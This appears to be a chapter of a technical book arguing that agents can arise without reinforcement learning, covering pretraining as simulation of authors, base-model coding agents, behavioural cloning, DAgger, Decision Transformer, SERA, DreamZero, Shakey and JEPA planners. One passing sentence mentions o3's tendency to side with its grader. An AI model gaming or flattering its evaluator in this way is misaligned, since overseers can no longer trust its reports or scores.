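$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

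Here $x_t$ is the next token and $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it. This looks like the reinforcement learning rule in the previous section, except that it has no factor $\hat A$, which measured how good the reward was, and the token was chosen by a human author rather than tried by the model. Pretraining on human text is therefore not reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

But much of that text records people pursuing goals. Suppose a web page contains a bug report followed by the commands that a programmer typed. To predict the next command well, it helps a great deal to take account of what the programmer was trying to do. We can write this as a sum over possible authors and aims $g$:

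$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_g p(g \mid c)\; p(x \mid c, g)$$

where $c$ is the text so far and $x$ is the continuation. A prompt changes which authors and aims are plausible. Say that one author in five who could have written the start of a text would fix the bug methodically, and the others would drift off. If each methodical step is three times as likely to come from the first kind of author, three such steps change the odds from 1:4 to 27:4. The methodical author now has a probability of 87%, and the predictor will mostly continue as that author would.

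These numbers are invented, but Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, measured a similar effect in base models, which have only been pretrained. They started each bug-fixing run with up to three steps from another model's attempt and let the base model continue. On 100 tasks, three borrowed steps raised the success rate from 24% to 33% for one model and from 28% to 42% for another. Part of the gain may come from information in those steps, such as the layout of the project. The format of the text mattered even more. The first model solved 33% of the tasks when the run was formatted as an ordinary technical log, but 4% when everything had to be in JSON, a strict data format, as one would expect from a system that continues familiar kinds of text.

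The essay *Simulators* (2022), published under the name janus, turned this idea into a general view of language models. It compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. On this view, the goal of fixing the bug belongs to the programmer the model is simulating, not to the model, and another prompt would produce a character with other goals. Jacob Andreas similarly argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that models trained to predict text can infer the beliefs and aims of its likely author.

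Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds added in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that the model needn't settle on one character. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. Each time someone regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that is still consistent with its earlier answers. This fits the formula, in which several possibilities keep some probability until the text rules them out.

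Some critics think this view credits language models with too much. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a language model as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. If so, the model isn't simulating a programmer with an aim, but only producing text that resembles a programmer's. ReAct's dependence on similar examples supports this criticism. But the criticism becomes harder to believe as runs get longer, because a coding agent's own edits can produce an error that nobody has ever written about, and its next command has to deal with that error.

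Eliezer Yudkowsky makes almost the opposite objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it. A model could therefore have abilities that none of its characters have, so we can't infer the model's limits from the characters it plays. This doesn't refute the view that models simulate characters.

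Another problem is that the view can fit almost any behaviour. Qin and colleagues' base models sometimes kept repeating the same command, or submitted their work before changing any code. Any failure, including these, could be described as the model simulating a confused programmer. As with rewards, the description is informative only when it predicts how behaviour will change, for instance when someone changes the prompt. The view also fits pretraining best, because later training can add tendencies that are hard to trace to any human author, such as o3's tendency to side with its grader.

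### The training that comes before the prompt

Prompted agents run in a loop that needs no reward, but their success doesn't show that an agent can do without reinforcement learning. The main reason is that nearly all deployed models have had reinforcement learning before anyone prompts them. Developers reward chat models for answers that people prefer, and they reward newer models for completing tasks with tools, so a model may have received millions of rewards before it is placed in the loop.

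This objection is correct about most current agents. For example, we can't infer from Gemini 3 Pro's score on SWE-bench Verified what the model could have done without its earlier training. How much reinforcement learning adds is a separate question, and answering it requires comparing models trained with and without it.

Instruction-tuned models are a less clear case, because their developers trained them to follow requests, often with rewards based on human feedback. Yao and colleagues found that one such version of GPT-3 solved 78% of the household games, compared with 71% for PaLM with the same examples. GPT-4, which was tested in the grid world, had been trained with reinforcement learning mostly to give good answers, not to find targets on a grid. These results suggest that a model can act towards a goal without rewards for that particular task, but the earlier rewards may still have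 taught it to follow instructions.

The best evidence comes from true base models. Until recently there was little of it, because base models don't reliably follow instructions or keep to the required format. *APTBench* (2025) considered most full agent benchmarks unusable for base models and tested the models with multiple-choice and completion questions instead. A year later, Qin and colleagues, largely the same researchers, ran six base models as agents without changing their weights. Their scaffold supplied the three opening steps, and it gave one hint if a model tried to submit without editing anything and one if it kept repeating itself.

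The six models solved between 4% and 39% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, depending on the model and the scaffold. The best of them did better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had been through reinforcement learning and solved 18% with SWE-agent, although on a different selection of tasks. Almost none of the models' success came from looking up answers online, since only 17 of 24,000 runs appeared to try. But the tasks come from public projects, so the models may have seen some of the fixes in pretraining.

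The base models were unreliable. With eight attempts per task, the best one solved 62% of the 500 tasks at least once, but only 14% every time. It ran tests in 86% of its runs with SWE-agent, but after a failed test it made a valid new edit only 32% of the time, and it formally submitted its work only 21% of the time. The version with further training did both at least twice as often. This suggests that pretraining had taught the model most of the skills the job required, but not to consistently continue after a failed test and submit its work.

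Reinforcement learning may influence even a base model. The pretraining data for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) included records of its developers' own reinforcement learning runs. A model trained on such records has never received a reward itself, but it has learned to predict behaviour that rewards shaped. Qin and colleagues' three opening steps also came from models with further training.

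Qin and colleagues could partly check for this because they trained a base model in stages. The model solved 10% of the tasks after training on general text and some questions and instructions, but before training on any records of agents at work. It solved 27% after the next stage, which added such records. That stage also taught the model to handle longer texts, so the records may not account for all of the improvement. The 10% result matters more here because it suggests that a model can sometimes fix real bugs before it has been trained with rewards or deliberately trained on agents' runs.

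The oldest experiments are in some ways the cleanest because Google trained PaLM before records of AI agents were common online, and Yao and colleagues wrote its examples by hand. PaLM could still find and use objects in most of the household games. The people who wrote its training text may themselves have learned from reward, but a defender of the "only way" claim who made that argument would change the claim from one about how to build an agent to one about where good examples come from.

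## Learning to act from demonstrations

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text that people happened to write. Imitation learning applies the same kind of training to deliberate demonstrations. Someone performs a task, and a learner fits a policy to the recording. The recording usually contains no rewards, so an agent trained this way is a fairly direct challenge to the claim that only learning from reward produces agents.

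### Behavioural cloning

The simplest version is behavioural cloning. An expert performs the task a number of times while a program records each situation $s$ and the action $a$ that the expert took in it. Supervised learning then finds the policy that best predicts the actions:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{(s,\,a)} -\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

A policy adds about 0.1 to this sum when it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when it gives that action a probability of 0.1. After training, the policy runs on its own, producing an action in each situation, and the world responds with the next situation. Supervised fine-tuning of a language model works the same way, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

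A recording of the engineer's can-collecting robot would contain only two kinds of entry, "high, search" and "low, recharge". A clone could learn the best policy from one entry of each kind and would never run its battery flat while learning. But like the engineer's rule, it would keep recharging even with the battery that never runs flat.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives two reasons why people often prefer demonstrations to rewards. Showing a robot how to grasp something is easier than writing a reward function for grasping, and a learner that copies the demonstrations doesn't have to explore.

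### How errors compound

A clone learns from situations the expert reached, but it has to act in situations it reaches itself. Suppose a clone learns to drive from a careful driver who never leaves the middle of the lane. If the clone drifts towards the kerb, it has no demonstration of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in the demonstrations.

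Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classical bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's error rate in the expert's situations, averaged over a task of $T$ steps. Until its first mistake, the clone is in situations that the expert would also have reached. The chance that it has made a mistake by any particular step is therefore at most the sum of the error rates for all the steps, which is $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Each of the $T$ steps then adds at most $T\epsilon$ to the expected number of mistakes, which gives

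$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and no step costs more than 1. With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, the bound is $0.01 \times 50^2 = 25$ mistakes.

A policy that is right 99% of the time in the expert's situations can still get half its steps wrong if all its errors fall on the first step and it never recovers. The clone then goes wrong immediately in half of its 50-step runs, but its average error rate in the expert's situations is still 0.5/50, or 0.01. If the chance of error is instead 1% at every step, and the clone still never recovers, it gets about 11 of the 50 steps wrong on average.

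Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again and repeat.

The error rate now refers to situations that the learner reaches itself, and the bound becomes

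$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If we only count mistakes, $u$ is 1 and the bound is $0.01 \times 50 = 0.5$. If a single mistake can send the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as high as 50, and the bound is 25 again. The figure of 0.5 also assumes that the learner can get its error rate down to 1% in this wider range of situations, which may be harder than doing so in the expert's. In tests, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

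With DAgger, a system can learn from its own experience without reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. It tries actions and learns from where they lead, but instead of rewards it receives corrections that identify the right action. This requires an expert who can provide the corrections.

### When long tasks are no harder

The quadratic bound is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues show, by analyzing whole runs, that cloning often avoids it. The classical argument starts from the average error rate per step, so its bound has to cover the case where errors fall where they do the most harm.

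The idea is easiest to see if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the learner is choosing from a finite list of policies that includes the expert's. Consider a policy on the list that departs from the expert at some point in 10% of runs. The chance that it agrees with 100 complete demonstrations is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. This is the same for runs of 50 steps and runs of 5,000. The demonstrations therefore rule out nearly all the policies that would often go wrong, however long the task is. Up to a constant, the expected shortfall is at most

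$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected total reward, $R$ is the largest total that a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies on the list and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, its length does not matter at all. If every step can earn 1, the shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

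Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that the clones did no worse on longer tasks. But the quadratic penalty can return if the learner has to fit a separate policy for every time step, or if the expert's choices are partly random and every step can earn a reward.

Another assumption is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning got much worse on longer tasks, and DAgger less so. It suggests that the main cause may be that the learner can't represent the expert's policy, rather than a shortage of data.

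Behavior cloning also assumes that the expert acts the way the learner should. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who slips at random at some steps, and a learner that should do what the expert would do without slipping. They prove that cloning may then need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The reason is roughly that only a recording without slips shows what the ideal expert would do near the end. With a 5% chance of slipping at each step, about one recording in 13 is free of slips over 50 steps, but only about one in 28,500 over 200 steps.

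The learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert, whose answers are still right 95% of the time, about situations the learner has reached itself. The number of rounds it needs then grows only with about the square of the length. This version of the result assumes that the learner knows how often and in what way the expert makes mistakes. In experiments with modular addition and school mathematics problems, a method based on this idea did much better than cloning when the expert was noisy, and about as well when it was not.

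Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A clone can only approximate the angle by which its teacher turns a joint, whereas it could copy a chess move exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need different corrections. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert closely will make at least one of them unstable. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any learned policy.

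The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data and produces a simple policy of this kind. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore studies changes to how the robot acts and how people collect the data, rather than to the learning procedure. One popular change is to have the policy choose a block of several actions at a time. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the usual reasoning is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build on each other. With blocks of eight, a task of 400 actions has only 50 decisions, but the robot can't react to anything that happens during a block. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough, so a driver who sometimes drifts and recovers may be a better teacher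 than one who never drifts.

### Asking for a high return

Plain cloning copies bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by labelling each recorded step with the total reward from that step to the end of the run. If a run earned 2, 2, 0 and 2, the labels are 6, 4, 2 and 2. The model learns to predict the action from the recent situations, actions and labels. To use it, one sets the first label to the desired total reward, and the program subtracts each reward from the label as it arrives.

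This can produce behaviour better than any in the data. In one example, a model trained on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when asked for the highest return, because it could combine good parts of different walks. In 2021 tests on nine standard datasets for controlling simulated robots, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score, compared with 63.9 for a leading method based on Q-learning and 46.4 for plain cloning. With plenty of data, though, cloning only the best recorded runs often worked about as well.

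The Decision Transformer learns from rewards for actions that other policies took, and it uses those rewards as labels. It therefore falls just outside the narrow definition of a reinforcement learning method. But because it still uses reward, it is weaker evidence than plain cloning that agents can do without it.

The method has a serious flaw when luck plays a part. Suppose a safe action always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recorded player chose each of them half the time. Anyone who wants to do well might ask for a return of 10. The model's choice then follows from Bayes' rule, which *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes in this form:

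$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)}\;\beta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\beta$ is the recorded player's policy and $R$ is the requested return. The right-hand side is $(0.1/0.05) \times 0.5 = 1$ for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The model therefore always gambles and earns 1 on average, although the safe action would earn 5 every time. Every recorded run that earned 10 came from a gamble, but conditioning on a return of 10 leaves out the gambles that failed.

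Asking for a lower return doesn't always help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while one of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. When asked for a return of 1, the model gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. More data would not change this. Paster and colleagues point out that most standard tests hid the problem because they involved little or no randomness.

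Their method fixes this by changing the labels. It groups the recorded runs so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment will respond, then labels each run with its group's average return. A lucky gamble gets the label −2.5 instead of 1. On the puzzle game 2048, this raised the score from 0.57 to 0.81, out of a possible 1.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a related error that can affect any model trained to predict an expert's actions. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. The model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. If the model isn't told where the prize is, it will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

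When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. In all its data, the opened box contained the prize, so the model predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it chose. The true probability is still one half. The expert's choice was evidence of the prize's location because the expert knew where it was, but the model's choice provides no such evidence because it was random.

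The mistake can persist even after the world has given its answer. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in file A or file B, and the programmers in the training data edited the right file 99% of the time. After an edit to the right file, the tests pass 70% of the time; after an edit to the wrong one, they always fail. A model picks file A at random, edits it, and the tests fail. With $\theta$ for the location of the bug, $a$ for the edit and $o$ for the test result, the two ways of updating are:

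$$\text{own action as evidence:}\quad p(\theta \mid a, o) \propto p(\theta)\,p(a \mid \theta)\,p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\text{own action as a choice:}\quad p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta)\,p(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second is correct and gives a 23% probability that the bug is in file A. The first includes the extra factor $p(a \mid \theta)$ and gives 97%. A model that updates the first way will probably keep editing the wrong file.

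Ortega and colleagues say that return-conditioned policies involve the same kind of mistake. The user chooses to ask for a return of 10, but the model treats that request as evidence that the gamble will succeed.

This problem does not arise in tasks where the model can see everything the expert knew. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) adds that the error should be small when most of the evidence comes from how the world responds, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. Further training can remove the error. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), it is efficient to learn the structure of a task from recordings first and correct the delusion afterwards, because the correction needs much less data.

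Language models show a similar pattern with their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make mistakes when the text contained their earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering reduced it. We would expect this if a model treats its mistakes as evidence that whoever wrote the text is careless, but the experiment doesn't show that this is the reason.

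### A coding agent trained by imitation

These problems have not stopped cloning from producing useful agents. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a coding agent with 32 billion weights by supervised fine-tuning alone. They started from Qwen 3-32B, an existing language model, and used a larger model, GLM-4.6, as the teacher. They produced the demonstrations in four steps:

1. A program picks a function at random from one of 121 software projects and tells the teacher that it has a certain kind of bug, chosen from a list of 51. There may be no such bug, but the teacher looks around and usually finds something to improve.
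2. The teacher writes a description of its change, like those that programmers attach to their work.
3. The teacher starts again with only the description and tries to reproduce the change.
4. A program calculates what share of the lines in the first change also appear in the second.

The student then learns to predict what the teacher wrote, including its reasoning and commands. The pipeline doesn't need to run a project's tests, so it works on projects that have none.

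The results below are for SWE-bench Verified, with room for about 32,000 tokens of text per run:

| Model | How it was trained | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | Starting point | 24.4% |
| SkyRL-Agent | Reinforcement learning from Qwen 3-32B | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | Reinforcement learning from Qwen 3-32B | 42.2% |
| SERA-32B | Imitation of GLM-4.6 | 49.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | The teacher | 60.8% |

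With twice as much room, SERA-32B solved 54.2%. All these scores are well below those of leading models, and their value is in comparing methods. Even for that they are only a rough guide, since the projects differed in more than the training method. (Matched comparisons of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are a separate matter.)

Shen and colleagues report that their method, SERA, is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning for equal performance. They compare the cost of reaching 39.4%, which was \$9,202 for SkyRL-Agent and an estimated \$352 for SERA. The ratio doesn't apply to SERA's best score, and it includes the cost of running the teacher and training the student but not of creating the teacher.

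Surprisingly, the demonstrations didn't have to be correct. Students did about equally well whether the teacher's second attempt had reproduced all of its first change or none of it. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) similarly found that leaving out demonstrations that failed the tests made almost no difference. Shen and colleagues suggest that at this stage students mainly learn skills such as finding their way around a project and turning an intention into an edit, which a failed attempt can also demonstrate. They think correctness may matter more once a student has these skills. The teacher's reasoning did matter. In a smaller experiment, students scored 41% with it in the data and 23% without it.

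This makes SERA a good example of learning without reward. Its training data weren't even filtered by success, except that the teacher judged its own first attempts and rejected about 2% of them.

The student also copied habits that made sense only in the teacher's setting. When Shen and colleagues used the student inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, it tried to call a "submit" tool that doesn't exist there. Small differences in the format of tool results could also make it repeat itself, for example by checking the same correct edit over and over.

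### Robots that predict what they will see

Many recent robot policies, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, are also trained by behavioral cloning. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to predict the motor commands people gave while operating a robot by remote control. These policies can handle many objects and instructions, but they have trouble with movements that were not in their demonstrations.

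Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, started instead from a model that generates video. Their system, DreamZero, has 14 billion weights and predicts both what the robot's cameras will see next and the actions that go with it. They split the prediction into two parts:

$$p(\text{video, actions} \mid \text{past, instruction}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past, instruction}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past, video})$$

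A single network learns to predict how the scene will change if the robot does what it was told, and to work out which movements would produce that change. The hope is that a model trained on a huge number of videos has already learned a lot about how objects move, and only has to learn how this particular robot's movements affect them.

After each block of actions, the program replaces the predicted images with the images the cameras recorded. Errors in the predicted video therefore don't carry over into the next prediction, though the robot still has to continue from wherever its actions have put it.

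Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of data from people operating a two-armed robot in 22 places, such as homes and shops. They trained the cloned policies on the same data, but those policies had already learned from thousands of hours of robot data. They tested all the policies in new places with new objects and scored how much of each task the robot completed. On kinds of task that were in the 500 hours, DreamZero averaged 62.2% and the best cloned policy averaged 27.4%. On tasks that weren't in the 500 hours, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the averages were 39.5% and 16.3%.

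These scores measure partial progress, and complete success was much rarer. On a different, one-armed robot, DreamZero fully completed 22.5% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 12.5% for GR00T N1.6 and 7.5% for π0.5. The cloned policies often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which suggests that they had learned what demonstrators usually do more than what the instruction meant. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a wrong video prediction, which the robot then carried out accurately.

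Predicting video also lets a robot learn from demonstrations that don't record motor commands, which ordinary behavioral cloning can't use directly. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing tasks, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved DreamZero's score on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42% in relative terms.

DreamZero uses its world model to predict a single future and then acts on that prediction. It doesn't search, which would involve predicting several futures and choosing among them.

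### How far a student can go

Shen and colleagues say that a student's performance is "largely bounded by the teacher's capability", and their results fit this. They trained one student with GLM-4.6 as its teacher and another with the weaker GLM-4.5-Air. The two students did equally well with small and medium amounts of data, but with more data the second levelled off at 46.6%, below its teacher's score of 50.5%.

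Students can sometimes do slightly better than their teachers. After training on 8,000 demonstrations from a single project, Django, a student solved 52.2% of that project's tasks and its teacher solved 51.2%. The difference is within the noise, but an advantage is plausible because the student had learned about the project in training, while the teacher had to read the code afresh each time. A student can also average out a teacher's random mistakes, or combine the good parts of several mediocre runs, as the Decision Transformer did with random walks. These advantages don't help much with a task that no demonstrator can do.

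Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because the system generates its own attempts and can keep the parts that work. But a system that almost never succeeds gets very little to learn from. Shen and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be the only way to make further progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger teacher.

The teacher may itself have been trained by reinforcement learning. The developers of the GLM models trained them this way, and Qwen 3-32B had also undergone reinforcement learning before SERA's training began. The experts that Foster and colleagues cloned had learned from reward as well. Sriraman and colleagues describe copying a teacher trained by reinforcement learning as one of the main successes of imitation for language models. In such cases the student acquires much of what the teacher learned from reward, without receiving a reward itself.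 SERA therefore shows that a developer can make a capable agent without doing any reinforcement learning, but not that the agent's abilities could have arisen without it.

DreamZero is better evidence for that stronger conclusion, because it learned from demonstrations by people, by predicting video and movements. It is much less reliable at its job than the coding agents are at theirs, but the lack of reinforcement learning may have little to do with this, since robotics is much harder in other ways.

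## Planning with a model of the world

Unlike DreamZero, a planner compares several possible futures before it acts. It therefore needs a model that can take a hypothetical action as input. People can write such a model by hand or train it on recordings, and neither requires a reward.

### Planning from a written description

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute published the planning program STRIPS in 1971, and planners still use its way of describing actions. STRIPS represents the world as a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true or false. A goal is a condition that the agent tries to make true.

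Suppose a robot is in a hall, a box is in a storeroom, and the door between them is shut. The goal is for the box to be in the hall, and the robot has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Robot in hall, door shut | Door open | Door shut |
| Enter the storeroom | Robot in hall, door open | Robot in storeroom | Robot in hall |
| Push the box out | Robot and box in storeroom, door open | Robot and box in hall | Robot and box in storeroom |

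The planner can search backwards from the goal. Only pushing puts the box in the hall, and the robot must be in the storeroom to push it. To enter the storeroom, the robot needs the door to be open, so the plan is to open the door, enter and push. This search is trivial because only one action is possible at each step. With ten possible actions at every step, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of 20 steps, so practical planners need good rules of thumb for which actions to try first.

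The robot needn't have pushed a box before, and it receives no reward. If someone changes the goal to "robot in storeroom", the robot can use the same description to make a different plan. The engineer's two-line rule for the can-collecting robot works for only one task.

Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS for Shakey, a wheeled robot with a camera that the institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey moved between rooms and pushed large blocks. In one demonstration, someone typed an instruction to push a block off a platform that Shakey couldn't climb. Shakey pushed a ramp to the platform, rolled up it and pushed the block off. While Shakey carried out a plan, a companion program called PLANEX checked which steps were still needed and possible, so Shakey could repeat a failed step or skip an unnecessary one.

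Shakey is an agent in the broad sense, and it pursued goals that people gave it at the time. Its main weakness was that people had to write the description of its world, which was feasible only because its rooms were simple.

### Planning again after every action

A plan goes out of date when something unexpected happens. Model predictive control, which engineers were using in industrial plants by the 1970s, deals with this by planning a short way ahead and doing so again and again:

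1. Observe the current situation.
2. Use the model to predict where various sequences of actions would lead.
3. Choose the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, such as the distance from a target.
4. Carry out the first action only, then return to step 1.

If the actions are continuous, such as the angle of a joint, the planner can't check every sequence. A common solution is the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences at random, keeps the best ones and samples more near those.

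Suppose an agent is at position 0 and its target is 3. Each action is a number that the model adds to the position, and the agent plans two actions ahead. The cost is the squared distance from the target at the end. In the first round, the planner happens to guess these four plans:

| Plan | Predicted final position | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 16 |

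It keeps the best two, (1, 1) and (2, 1), and averages them to get (1.5, 1). This plan would end at 2.5, slightly worse than the best guess, but the next round of guesses is centred on it. The two plans it kept differ only in their first action, so the next round would mainly vary that action.

If the planner stops here, the agent takes the first action, 1.5. Suppose it slips and only reaches 1.2. The rest of the old plan would take it to 2.2, well short of the target. Instead, the agent plans again from 1.2, looking for two actions that add up to 1.8. This corrects for the slip without the agent learning anything or changing its model.

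Real planners try many more plans. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try 300 plans per round, keep the best 30, and repeat this up to 30 times. They note that the method may still miss the best plan and gets harder to use as the number of possible actions grows.

### Planning towards a picture

One can learn the model from recordings instead of writing it. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people use "world model" for several things, including video generators and models that jointly predict observations and actions. A planner needs the kind that predicts the results of a given action.

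Predicting every pixel of a future image wastes effort on details that don't matter, such as the position of each blade of grass. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, avoids this. An encoder $E$ turns each image $x_t$ into a set of numbers $z_t$, called its encoding, and a predictor $P$ predicts the next encoding from the current one and an action:

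$$z_t = E(x_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(z_t, a_t)$$

To set a goal, someone supplies a picture $x_g$ of the desired result. The planner then searches for the actions whose predicted result has an encoding close to the picture's:

$$\min_{a_1,\ldots,a_H}\; \bigl\lVert \hat z_{H+1} - E(x_g) \bigr\rVert$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions planned ahead. This is the same calculation as in the example above, with encodings in place of positions.

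Training has to prevent collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same encoding. This is the easiest way to make encodings predictable, but it makes every goal look already achieved. Maes and colleagues add a training term that spreads the encodings out in a bell curve. Another common approach is to train the encoder first and keep it fixed while the predictor learns.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, took this second approach. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict the encodings of the hidden parts. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the intended task or whether it succeeded. A predictor can learn from failed attempts what a bad movement leads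 to, even though they may be bad examples for a clone.

They tested the planner on arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. For comparison they used Octo, a policy that other researchers had trained by behavioural cloning on more than a million robot runs. Assran and colleagues trained it further on the collection that their own 62 hours came from. The average success rates were:

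| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a given position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The planner had no training on these tasks and never received a reward, but the researchers did give it some help. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the program moved on to the next picture after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

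Planning was slow, at 16 seconds per action. A planner that used Cosmos, a model that generates video, needed four minutes per action and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is some evidence that predicting encodings works better than predicting images, although the Cosmos planner also had only a tenth as many guesses per round.

### Distance as a reward

One could object that distance from the goal is a kind of reward. If we reverse the signs of the costs in the example, the four plans have rewards of −4, −1, 0 and −16, and the planner picks the plan with the highest reward. We can treat Shakey the same way, with a reward of 1 when the goal condition becomes true.

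This description is correct, and it supports the claim that goals can be expressed as rewards, but not the claim that only learning from reward produces agents. The planner calculates the distance itself, for futures it has only predicted, and the result changes none of its weights. V-JEPA 2's predictor learned only from its prediction errors, which didn't depend on what the robot would later be asked to do, so the same weights could be used for the cup and the box.

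The distance also differs from a reward in Sutton and Barto's model because it depends on the agent's own encoder. A picture of a cup on a table also shows the arm's position and the lighting, and the encoder determines how much these affect the distance. Two robots with different encoders could therefore get the same goal picture and aim for somewhat different things.

Another objection is that planning has always been part of reinforcement learning, and Sutton and Barto's book does have a chapter on it. One of the chapter's main examples is Dyna, a version of Q-learning that also records where each action led and what reward it brought. After every real step, Dyna simulates several more by drawing them from this record and repeating the Q-learning update on each. In a small maze, Dyna with 50 simulated steps per real step needed about three attempts to find a near-optimal route, while ordinary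 Q-learning needed about 25.

Dyna uses planning to learn more from the rewards the agent has received. V-JEPA 2's model was trained without rewards and doesn't predict them. So although planning is part of the field of reinforcement learning, planners don't have to learn from reward.

### Smaller and larger successors

LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and learns its encoder and predictor together in a few hours on a single graphics processor. Maes and colleagues compared it with DINO-WM, which plans with a large image encoder that other researchers had already trained. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. It did better at pushing a T-shaped block into place and at moving a two-jointed arm, slightly worse at moving a cube, and worse at the simplest task, getting from one room to another. The goals were close, mostly 25 time steps away.

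Even when a model is trained without reward, reward may have shaped the data it learns from. The recordings of the two-jointed arm came from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The recordings of the two rooms are a cleaner example of learning without reward, because they came from a simple hand-written rule with some noise added. Maes and colleagues say the recorded behaviour doesn't have to be good, as long as it covers enough of what can happen.

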